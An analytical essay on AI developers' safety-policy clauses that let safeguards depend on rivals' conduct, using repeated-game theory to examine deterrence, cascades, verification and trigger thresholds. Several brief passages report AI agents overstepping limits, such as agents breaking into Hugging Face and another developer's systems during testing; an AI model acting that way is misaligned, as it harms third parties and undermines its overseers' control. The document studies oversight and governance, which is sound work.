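# Designing AI safeguard clauses that respond to rivals without a race to the bottom

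## What competitor-conditional clauses say and the repeated game behind them

A competitor-conditional clause is a provision in an AI developer's safety policy that makes the developer's safeguards depend on what rival developers do. A safeguard is any measure that keeps an AI model from causing serious harm or helping someone else cause it. Many safeguards limit what users can get from the model. The developer can train the model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, run a second program that screens questions and answers, or open the riskiest abilities only to vetted customers. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy, or restrict what the model can do unsupervised in case its own aims turn out to be bad.

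A frontier safety policy is the document in which a developer promises these measures. It lists the abilities that would make a new model dangerous, describes the developer's tests for them, and commits the developer to having certain safeguards in place before it releases, or sometimes before it continues building, a model with those abilities. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both have such policies, and both policies include clauses about rivals.

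Safeguards take money and time, and they turn away some legitimate customers. If a rival releases an equally capable model without them, a person bent on harm can use that model instead, so the careful developer still carries the burden while the world gets little of the protection. A clause that lets the careful developer relax its safeguards in that case spares it the burden. The prospect may also discourage the rival from dropping safeguards first, provided the rival would be worse off facing a relaxed competitor. But each company can then use the other's conduct as an excuse to weaken its own safeguards, and they may follow one another down in a race to the bottom.

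### OpenAI's permission to adjust downward

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology and chemistry, a High model could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it opens up a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

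Section 4.3, "Marginal risk", contains the exception. The trigger (the event that permits a developer to relax its safeguards) occurs when another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce it. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it could adjust the level of safeguards it requires in that capability area. It must first judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information that supports this.

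This wording gives OpenAI considerable discretion. The company "could" adjust, so a rival cannot be sure that OpenAI would respond. A single rival is enough to trigger the clause. OpenAI sets no limit on how long the reduced safeguards would last and describes no procedure for raising them again. However, a rival's unguarded biology model would not be grounds under section 4.3 for OpenAI to loosen its cybersecurity safeguards.

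Rivals' conduct also counts in OpenAI's ordinary deployment decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards for a given release are sufficient. Under section 4.2, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies safeguard them. The conditions in section 4.3 do not apply to this judgement, so a rival can influence OpenAI's safeguards without anyone having confirmed a breach. The group could accept safeguards that it would have rejected without the rival's model, and the wording would not require OpenAI to describe the result as an adjustment.

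### Anthropic's clauses before and after February 2026

Anthropic began with something close to OpenAI's approach. Version 2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in October 2024, let the company deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only with the matching Required Safeguards in place. A footnote added that Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required of itself if a rival passed such a threshold without equivalent protections. Few readers seem to have given this exception much weight. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay from inside the company that came out with the next major version, points out that the policy had always included language of this kind, and concedes that people could easily see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast".

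That next version took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) describes it on its policy updates page as a comprehensive rewrite. News coverage focused on what was removed. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capability far outstripped safety research, and an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

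Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, opens with a collective action problem. The risk to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic grants that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separates the measures it expects to carry out whatever other companies do from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors", sets out when rivals' conduct would bind Anthropic to more than the measures it already plans.

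| Scenario | What must be true | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Meet or exceed those competitors' overall level of risk reduction, as far as Anthropic can assess it, and delay until it does |
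| General upleveling | Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Every commitment in the table favors stronger safeguards. Anthropic undertakes to match or exceed rivals that do well on safety and, when it is the sole leader, to use its lead for safety work. Nothing in the appendix permits it to lower a safeguard because a rival has lowered one.

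Suppose, however, that Anthropic has a highly capable model and a rival with weak or unproven protections is about to have one too. Anthropic's commitments to delay then no longer apply, because it has neither a clear lead nor strong evidence that all its competitors are careful. OpenAI's section 4.3 addresses this situation, but Appendix A has no row for it.

Anthropic handles this in the rules for its Risk Reports, the assessments it publishes every three to six months. The rules provide for a "marginal risk analysis", an argument that the risks from Anthropic's own systems are relatively low given the risks that other companies' systems unavoidably pose. Anthropic may base a decision to go ahead partly on this argument even when it judges the industry-wide risk to be high. It must then also publish how its models and protections compare with its competitors', how it used the comparison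 in its assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major part, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

This lets Anthropic lower its safeguards, in some respects more freely than OpenAI can. Anthropic does not have to identify a particular breach by a particular rival, and it does not promise to remain more protective than the rival it cites. The limit is a list of measures it expects to keep regardless of what others do, such as its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's clause explicitly allows it to lower safeguards under certain conditions, whereas Anthropic makes explicit commitments to raise safeguards that lapse when rivals are careless. Anthropic must also explain itself if it carries on.

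### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Both scenarios in which Anthropic commits to delay depend on a model being "highly capable". Anthropic uses the phrase for a model that it concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and development, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as a very high bar. The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if the company were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the rate it would see without significant AI contributions, where automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend looks likely to steepen.

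On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions of the filing. Anthropic based the determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and explicitly not on observations of current models. One day earlier, in the technical report for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The company wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow.

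The determination does not by itself create obligations for Anthropic under Appendix A. A forecast about future models does not make any existing model highly capable, although the "in the lead" scenario also covers a model that Anthropic will imminently develop. That scenario also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, and the scenario of careful competitors requires strong evidence about every one of them. Anthropic could have met its own threshold many months earlier and still have no obligations under either scenario if it could not tell what its rivals had.

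The evidence is hard to interpret even with inside access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR derived an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, against a threshold of 2, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned toward "not yet". An assessor would usually have far less evidence about a rival's models.

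In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly moved toward more caution in public, and the reasons they gave concerned their own models. OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Anthropic then disclosed a pause of several weeks after incidents of its own (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). In August, OpenAI adopted new safety practices because its coming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented this step as a move in a contest. On 30 November, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). It also plans a policy on the pace of development by 15 January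 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Steps like these are not part of the competitor clauses. Anthropic had expressly kept the freedom to pause in cases that Appendix A does not cover, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), calls the company's latest measures "voluntary and unilateral". Amodei expects other companies to follow, because recruits choose the more responsible company and tell the ones they turned down why, and customers and journalists sometimes apply the same pressure. He calls this a race to the top, while granting that commercial competition toward the bottom is "very real". Game theorists have studied, in a simpler form, whether a company that restrains itself without conditions invites imitation or exploitation.

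### One quarter of the game

In a simplified model, two developers, A and B, each choose a safeguard level every quarter, from 1 (all of a promised protection in place) to 0 (none of it). Real safeguards do not lie on one scale. Points stand for whatever the companies care about, from revenue to their own exposure to a disaster, and all the numbers are illustrative. When both keep full safeguards, each earns 3 points a quarter. A developer that relaxes, or lowers its level, by an amount x gains 2x points because it ships sooner and turns away fewer customers. The other developer loses 4x points because it loses business and shares in the added danger. A's points in a quarter are therefore 3 + 2*a* − 4*b*, where *a* and *b* are the amounts by which A and B have relaxed.

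With each side either keeping everything or dropping everything, there are four possible outcomes. A's points come first in each cell.

| | B keeps full safeguards | B relaxes fully |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps full safeguards | 3, 3 | −1, 5 |
| A relaxes fully | 5, −1 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its safeguards, A earns 5 by relaxing its own and 3 by keeping them. If B relaxes, A earns 1 by relaxing and −1 by keeping its safeguards. Relaxing earns A 2 more points either way, and the same is true for B. So in a single quarter, two self-interested developers both relax and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by keeping their safeguards.

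Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma, after a story of two suspects who each do better by betraying the other but are worse off if both betray than if neither does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies in July. Whether it fits depends on the payoffs. If Amodei is right that responsible conduct brings in recruits and customers, the gain from relaxing is smaller than 2, and if it fell below zero there would be no dilemma and no need for a clause.

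### Why repetition can deter

AI companies release models quarter after quarter, and each sees at least some of what the other did. They are therefore playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer can make its conduct next quarter depend on its rival's conduct this quarter. Suppose a point next quarter is worth 0.9 of a point now, a point in two quarters 0.81, and so on. A company that expects both sides to keep full safeguards forever, earning 3 points each quarter, then values its prospects at 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30 points.

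The simplest conditional rule is tit for tat, which starts with full safeguards and then copies what the rival did in the previous quarter. Suppose B follows it and A considers dropping its safeguards for one quarter. A gains 2 points at once. Next quarter B copies the relaxation and A loses 4 points, worth 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 today. A ends up 1.6 points worse off, so it does better to keep its safeguards. Gains and losses are proportional to the size of the relaxation, so a relaxation of one tenth would gain A 0.2 points and lose it 0.36.

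The general requirement is the deterrence condition: a developer must lose more from its rivals' responses than it gains by relaxing first. For a full response one quarter later, that means

(weight on next quarter) × (cost of the rival's response) > (gain from relaxing).

The condition can fail if A gives too little weight to the future or if B's response costs A too little. With a gain of 2 and a cost of 4, A must value next quarter more than half as much as this one. A company racing toward a stock market listing, or one that believes the next model will settle the contest, may not. With the weight at 0.9, the response must cost A more than about 2.2 points. If B's relaxation cost A only 2, the discounted loss would be 1.8, and A would relax even though it expected B to follow.

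The safety conditions in the real clauses can weaken the deterrence that the game relies on. A response deters by hurting the rival, but OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and Anthropic's marginal argument likewise rests on its own contribution being small. A relaxation that meets such a test can hurt the rival commercially but adds little danger, so the better a clause satisfies its safety condition, the more its deterrence depends on the rival's fear of losing market share. If 3 of the 4 points in the example are lost business, A still loses 2.7 in today's terms, which is enough to deter it. If only 2 are, A loses 1.8, which is not enough.

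Any deterrence Appendix A provides works the same way as tit for tat's, though Appendix A looks gentler. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors gives them a reason to stay careful only because the promise lapses if one of them does not. If Anthropic had pledged full safeguards unconditionally, a rival in the running example could relax its own and get 5 points every quarter while Anthropic got −1.

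### How a response becomes a cascade

The calculation that left A 1.6 points behind assumes that A restores its safeguards in the second quarter and keeps them up while B is relaxed. A company with a competitor-conditional clause of its own might not, because B has just dropped its safeguards, which would trigger that clause. The table gives the total value of A's and B's prospects, counted from the quarter in which A first moves, when B plays tit for tat throughout.

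| What A does | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps full safeguards throughout | 30 | 30 |
| Relaxes for one quarter, then restores for good | 28.4 | 27.8 |
| Relaxes once, then copies B's previous quarter | 21.6 | 18.4 |
| Relaxes and never restores | 14 | 8 |

When A copies B after the first step, the two alternate. A relaxes its safeguards in the first quarter, B in the second and A again in the third, and nothing in either rule ends the cycle. Each company can truthfully say that it is only responding. If A never restores its safeguards, B doesn't either, and both earn 1 from the second quarter on. A cascade is a chain in which each developer's relaxation triggers the next developer's. With more than two developers, the chain need not return to the one that started it, since C may respond to B without ever having had a dispute with A.

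Every row in which A relaxes leaves it below 30, so a well-informed A would not start. The danger lies in the cases where the chain starts anyway. B may believe that A has relaxed when it has not, which makes B's response a false trigger, and A's own clause then takes the response for a first breach. Or a newcomer with little to lose may find that the deterrence condition does not hold for it, relax, and set off clauses that the established developers wrote with one another in mind. The threat that keeps A honest is also what carries the damage onward once somebody has moved. How much of the threat survives if the drafter weakens the chain depends on the clause's separate parts, and whoever writes one has to settle the following:

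1. who confirms that a rival has crossed the line, and on what evidence;
2. how many rivals must cross it before the developer may relax;
3. whether a doubtful or accidental breach goes unanswered;
4. how far safeguards fall, which includes the matching rate (the share of a rival's relaxation that the developer copies) and any margin it promises to keep above that rival;
5. the floor, meaning the safeguards that no trigger can relax;
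6. what the developer must declare and justify, and how much notice it gives, before it relaxes;
7. how long the relaxation lasts;
8. whether the developer would still want to carry out its threat when the time came;
9. how the developers bring safeguards back up after a cascade.

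## Confirming that a rival has crossed the line

Before a developer can respond to a rival's breach, somebody has to confirm that it happened. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework requires two findings for this, one about the rival's capability and one about its safeguards. Outsiders can often establish the capability, but the safeguards are harder to assess because many are visible only to the rival's own staff.

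### What outsiders can find out

Anyone can pay for access to a released model and test it. If a tester gets the model to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, the model has the ability and its safeguards did not stop the tester. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge or its developer may have trained it to refuse. OpenAI avoids this problem with its own models by testing versions that almost never refuse, but it has no such version of a rival's model. Even with these versions, it treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model could do.

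A successful attack does not prove that the rival's safeguards are worse than anyone else's. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden questions, in every system it tested. But for biological misuse, one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. To decide whether two companies' safeguards are comparable, the same testers would have to attack both and measure the effort.

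Developers also publish system cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI promises to include information about safeguards when a model is beyond the High threshold, but it may redact or summarise that information for safety or to protect its intellectual property. A system card can reveal a breach if the company admits to lacking some kind of safeguard, but a reassuring card is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because the company wrote it.

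Companies sometimes disclose their own failures. In August 2026, Meta became the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to reveal that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. An admission like this proves that a control failed on one occasion, but it does not establish whether the company had comparable controls. Leaks can expose what a company would never disclose, but recipients usually cannot test them, and the leaker may have a grievance.

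It is harder for outsiders to check a rival's protections against theft of a model's weights, its controls on models that staff use internally, and nearly everything about models it has not released. OpenAI's trigger applies even if a rival develops a dangerous system without releasing it, so it covers the cases where outsiders know least. A rival may also deliberately hide a model's capabilities, which the economists Fudenberg and Koh have analysed.

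### The same demand for evidence, with opposite effects

OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" the rival's conduct, but it does not define the phrase, and section 4.3 names no outside body to do this. Under the framework's general rules, the internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee provides oversight. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion but does not have to. OpenAI must back up its claim to remain more protective than the rival, but it is not required to publish its evidence that the rival crossed the line.

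Anthropic uses similar words in Appendix A, which requires "clear evidence" in one scenario and "strong evidence" in the other two. Anthropic doesn't define these terms either, and it concedes that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether a scenario applies.

Missing evidence has opposite effects in the two policies. Under section 4.3, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place if it cannot confirm a breach. If Anthropic cannot establish that its competitors are careful, its commitment to match them and delay does not apply. A stricter standard of proof would make OpenAI relax its safeguards less often, but it would also narrow the cases in which Anthropic's commitment applies.

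A drafter could fix this by reversing the default in Anthropic's clause, so that the company would match its competitors' best practice unless strong evidence showed that one of them was careless. Anthropic would probably object, as it argues at the start of its policy, that a careless rival could hide what it was doing and move ahead while Anthropic held back. That objection has some force, but it is a reason to find out what rivals are doing, not to treat ignorance as evidence of carelessness.

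Both companies have also left themselves a route with no minimum standard of evidence about rivals, Anthropic through its marginal risk analysis and OpenAI through its ordinary deployment decisions under section 4.2. Raising the standard in section 4.3 alone would give a developer a reason to use these routes instead.

### What an outside check adds

Suppose B's own team checks every quarter whether A has relaxed its safeguards, and A has done so in one quarter out of ten. The team leans toward finding a breach because that would let B ship sooner. It flags 90% of real breaches, but it also flags 20% of the quarters without one. Over 1,000 quarters, the team correctly flags 90 of the 100 quarters with a breach and wrongly flags 180 of the other 900. Only 90 of its 270 flags, or one in three, are correct.

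Even if B's staff were more careful and wrongly flagged only 5% of the quarters without a breach, they would raise 45 mistaken flags alongside 90 correct ones, so a third of their flags would be wrong. Breaches are rare in this example, so even a low error rate across the many quarters without one accounts for a large share of the flags.

Now suppose that an outside body with no stake in the result examines each of the 270 flags using its own evidence. It upholds 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the mistaken ones, which leaves 81 correct and 9 mistaken. A confirmed breach is then real 90% of the time. The price is that detection falls from 90% to 81%, because the outside body wrongly rejects 9 real breaches. The benefit depends on how often rivals really do relax:

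| Quarters in which A has really relaxed | B's flags that are right, when B judges alone | Confirmed breaches that are real, with the outside check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 45% |
| 1 in 10 | 33% | 90% |
| 1 in 2 | 82% | 99% |

In the running example, the outside check strengthens deterrence even though B misses more real breaches, because A is much less likely to face a response when it behaves. Relaxing for a quarter gains A 2 points, and A loses 3.6 points in today's terms if B responds in full. When B judges alone, A faces a response 90% of the time if it relaxes and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Relaxing therefore raises the risk by 70 percentage points, an expected loss of 0.7 × 3.6 = 2.52 points. With the outside check, the chances are 81% and 1%, so relaxing raises the risk by 80 percentage points and the expected loss is 2.88 points.

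More checks do not always help. A third check as accurate as the outside body's would cut detection to about 73% while removing almost no further mistakes, since few remain. A would then lose only 2.62 points by relaxing.

The gain also depends on the outside body's independence. If it worked only from B's file, it would tend to repeat B's errors. If it upheld half of the mistaken flags, for example, it would confirm 90 of them alongside the 81 correct ones, and fewer than half of the confirmed breaches would be real. Even an honest auditor could easily end up in this position if B paid and briefed it.

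Checking also takes time, and a later response deters A less because A gives less weight to later quarters. With the outside check, A loses 2.88 points if the response comes one quarter after the breach and about 2.1 if it comes four quarters after. At five quarters A loses only 1.9 and does better to relax. A drafter could therefore allow several months for confirmation, but not a year and a half.

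### Why both sides need the same verdict

If B decides alone whether A has crossed the line, A knows what A did but not what B saw. Game theorists call this private monitoring. Each player receives its own signal about the other's conduct, which may be wrong and which the other player cannot see. Under public monitoring, all players see the same signal, which may also be wrong.

Private monitoring makes cooperation fragile in two ways. First, B may respond to a mistaken signal that A cannot see, which can start a cascade in which each company is convinced that the other began it. Second, B's threat to respond may not be credible. If the arrangement is working and A hardly ever relaxes, B should conclude that a bad signal is probably a mistake, as in the top row of the table, and that acting on it would only start a damaging fight. But if B never acts on bad signals, A can relax without fear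 of a response.

A shared verdict helps with both problems. If a body that A and B both recognise announces that A relaxed its safeguards, A expects B's response and knows the reason for it. Even if A is innocent, it can wait for the response to end without treating it as a new breach. B can carry out the response despite its doubts, because what it does now affects whether A takes the next verdict seriously.

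Two 1998 papers show when players can create such a verdict themselves by announcing what they have seen. Olivier Compte's *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* shows that players can do better by waiting to announce several periods' observations at once. Waiting reduces the losses from mistaken punishment, but a player may meanwhile work out what the others saw, which can give it a reason to misreport. Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima's *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* addresses the incentive to misreport by making each player's payoff independent of its own reports.

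The theory would favour a judge whose own interests do not depend on the answer. Under Section 4.3, however, OpenAI judges the rival, and a finding against the rival lets OpenAI relax its own safeguards. With three or more developers, C could help judge A's conduct toward B, but only if the finding did not let C relax its safeguards too. A clause triggered by any rival's breach would give C the same interest in the finding as B.

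It is less clear how much private signals damage cooperation in practice. Masaki Aoyagi, V. Bhaskar and Guillaume Fréchette tested this in a laboratory for *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2019). Their subjects played the same repeated prisoner's dilemma, but some saw each other's past choices exactly, some shared a noisy public signal, and some each received a noisy private one. Subjects sustained cooperation in all three conditions. Those with noisy signals used more complex strategies and were more lenient, meaning slower to punish an apparent defection, than those who saw the choices exactly.

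This is partly good news for drafters, because people can cooperate without a shared verdict if they make allowances for error. But the subjects played a simple game whose rules and payoffs the experimenters had explained. A company does not know how often its intelligence about rivals is wrong, and its staff may be under pressure to act on it. The clause or the people applying it would have to supply the leniency that kept cooperation going in the laboratory, and section 4.3 does not require any.

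### Who could deliver a verdict today

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body in the Commerce Department, has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading systems the public has never seen, according to The Next Web. Developers often submit versions with reduced guardrails so that CAISI can test for dangerous abilities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI can therefore confirm that a rival's model has a High capability, even before release. But testing a model without its guardrails doesn't show how well the guardrails work.

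CAISI has publicly compared companies' models. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. This comparison is close to the finding that section 4.3 calls for, at least on safeguards against misuse.

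An adverse finding about an American company would be more awkward. Companies that submit unreleased models by agreement might stop if the results allowed their competitors to relax their safeguards. Political pressure is another concern. The White House removed CAISI's newly chosen director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In August, it discussed a framework for evaluating frontier models with several large developers but did not publish it, and Nolan reported that critics feared Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Other companies can hardly rely on a finding based on a standard they cannot read.

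The UK institute measures how much effort it takes to defeat a model's safeguards, so it has experience with the harder half of the question. The same measurements of named rivals' models would give a developer a usable basis for comparison, but they would not cover a company's security or internal controls.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has seen more of a company from the inside. It had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the arrangement as "employee-like access" and says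 the company wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

Even this access did not settle whether Anthropic had met its own threshold. METR's 95% confidence interval for the speed-up, measured on a composite of benchmark scores, ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes values below and above the required doubling. The central estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Checking the second explanation depends partly on knowing how other companies train their models, which access to Anthropic alone cannot show.

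Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative from the published version. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers, but those developers are the ones who would need the evidence to check a trigger for themselves. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected the evidence behind them. A clause can work on that basis because A and B need to share only the verdict.

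Whether they would trust it depends on METR's willingness to disagree with the companies that give it access, and there is some evidence of this. After reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the sample size and framing of the staff survey behind part of it. That willingness may not be enough if a company deliberately deceives METR. Anthropic supplied unredacted drafts and internal materials for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but the reviewers acknowledged that their methods would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review.

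METR is also unusually well placed to compare companies because it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. But confidentiality probably prevents it from using what it learned at one company to judge another. Under Anthropic's rules, reviewers assess Anthropic's own report and must not disclose confidential information. If that report relied on a comparison with competitors, the reviewer could assess Anthropic's reasoning, but could not easily reveal that it knew the comparison was wrong from its work with a competitor.

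In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety. They agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. As Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments provides for comparing one company with another. Each auditor could find that its client met the client's own standard, and a rival would still not know whether the two standards were comparable. If the companies agreed on one standard and let the auditors publish a pass or fail against it, they would have most of what a shared verdict requires.

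### Safeguards that nobody has shown

None of these bodies can judge a safeguard it has not seen, and the developers with the most to hide have the least reason to give them access. A competitor-conditional clause could make those developers more reluctant, since a bad report would let competitors relax their own safeguards. The trigger might therefore catch only companies honest enough to cooperate with the people checking them.

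A clause that treats a refusal to cooperate as a breach could wrongly implicate careful companies, which also keep secrets, as Anthropic's redactions show. If 80% of careless developers and 40% of careful ones would refuse an inspection, and one developer in ten is careless, a refusal raises the probability that a developer is careless from 10% to only about 18%. That may justify a closer look, but it falls far short of rigorous confirmation.

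The drafter could instead limit the trigger to safeguards that outsiders can test, such as protections against misuse in released models. This would prevent many false triggers, but developers could then cut protections that outsiders can't test, including security against theft, without fear of a response. In the running example, A is deterred only if relaxing its safeguards raises the chance of a response by at least 56 percentage points. Outsiders are unlikely to detect changes to a company's internal controls reliably enough to come close to that, so including those controls in the trigger would add false alarms and little deterrence.

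A third possibility is to reward disclosure. Anthropic says that its Appendix A commitments depend on other developers investing in "legible demonstrations" that they take safety seriously. If a company let a trusted evaluator inspect its hidden safeguards, competitors could promise not to relax their own in response to rumours about them. The evaluator would need to publish only its conclusion. This works best for companies with good safeguards. A careless company would not take part, and its rivals would have to rely on tests of its released models.

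Legislation could require developers to admit outside evaluators. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists principles that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed for a US law, including mandatory testing and auditing and embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Anthropic's own policy also describes third-party governance of all relevant developers as the best way to decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. A US law would give evaluators access to American companies, but a developer in China could still keep them out. A US company that suspected that developer of neglecting security would have little evidence beyond the models the developer had released.

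## The number of rivals that must cross before a developer relaxes

A developer that has confirmed one rival's breach still needs to know whether that is enough to trigger the clause. A drafter can require a breach by any one rival, by a set number such as two, or by all of them. The drafter can also weight rivals by capability or market share and require a certain total. The choice affects how often a mistake triggers the clause and how many rivals can relax before the developer responds.

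OpenAI's threshold is one rival, because section 4.3 refers to "another" frontier developer. There is a good argument for this threshold for misuse, since the first model without safeguards causes most of the harm. The argument is weaker for security, because a rival's failure to protect its own weights does not make OpenAI's weights less attractive to thieves.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors refers to "all competitors" with highly capable models. Because this is a promise to keep safeguards up, a single doubtful competitor is enough to suspend it, even though it sounds like the strictest of the rules. If there were six such competitors, all careful, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have strong evidence about all six only 26% of the time. Only the weaker promise to adopt better protections can rest on a single good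 example, since it refers to "a competitor".

Under OpenAI's trigger and Anthropic's commitments to delay, a rival counts only if its models pass a capability threshold. This is a crude form of weighting, in which a rival counts fully or not at all.

### The price of ignoring a lone breach

Suppose B watches six rivals and, each quarter, has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that any given rival has relaxed. If these mistakes are independent, B makes at least one mistake in 26% of quarters (1 − 0.95⁶), or about once a year. It makes two or more in only 3% of quarters, or about once every seven or eight years.

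Requiring two breaches removes most false triggers but leaves a lone breach unanswered. In the table, B detects a real breach 90% of the time, and the offender loses 3.6 points in today's terms when B responds, as it did with two developers. A rival gains 2 points by relaxing for a quarter, so the expected loss in the last column must exceed 2 to deter it. For the weighted rule, the six rivals have 40, 25, 15, 10, 6 and 4% of their combined sales, and B relaxes when the rivals it has flagged account for at least 25%.

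| B relaxes if it finds a breach by | Chance when nobody has relaxed | Chance when one rival has relaxed | That rival's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one rival | 26% | 92% | 2.4 |
| At least two rivals | 3% | 21% | 0.6 |
| All six rivals | Practically never | Practically never | 0 |
| Rivals with 25% of sales, when the largest relaxes | 10% | 91% | 2.9 |
| Rivals with 25% of sales, when the 10% company relaxes | 10% | 14% | 0.1 |

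If the clause requires at least two rivals to relax, the first to do so earns 5 points a quarter instead of 3. If a second rival followed, it would raise the chance of a response from 21% to 84% and lose 2.3 points, so the clause deters it. One rival can therefore profit from relaxing, which rewards moving first. If all six must relax, only the last careful company faces the threat of a response. Even if that company relaxed too, B would detect all six breaches only 53% of the time.

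The sales-weighted rule works well for large rivals, but sales are a poor measure of danger. A small company could release a highly capable model that anyone can download, and B would ignore it under this clause. Weighting by capability would catch that company, but B might then respond to a rival whose relaxation had taken few of its customers. The right weights depend on whether the drafter mainly wants to avoid pointless safeguards or to deter competitors.

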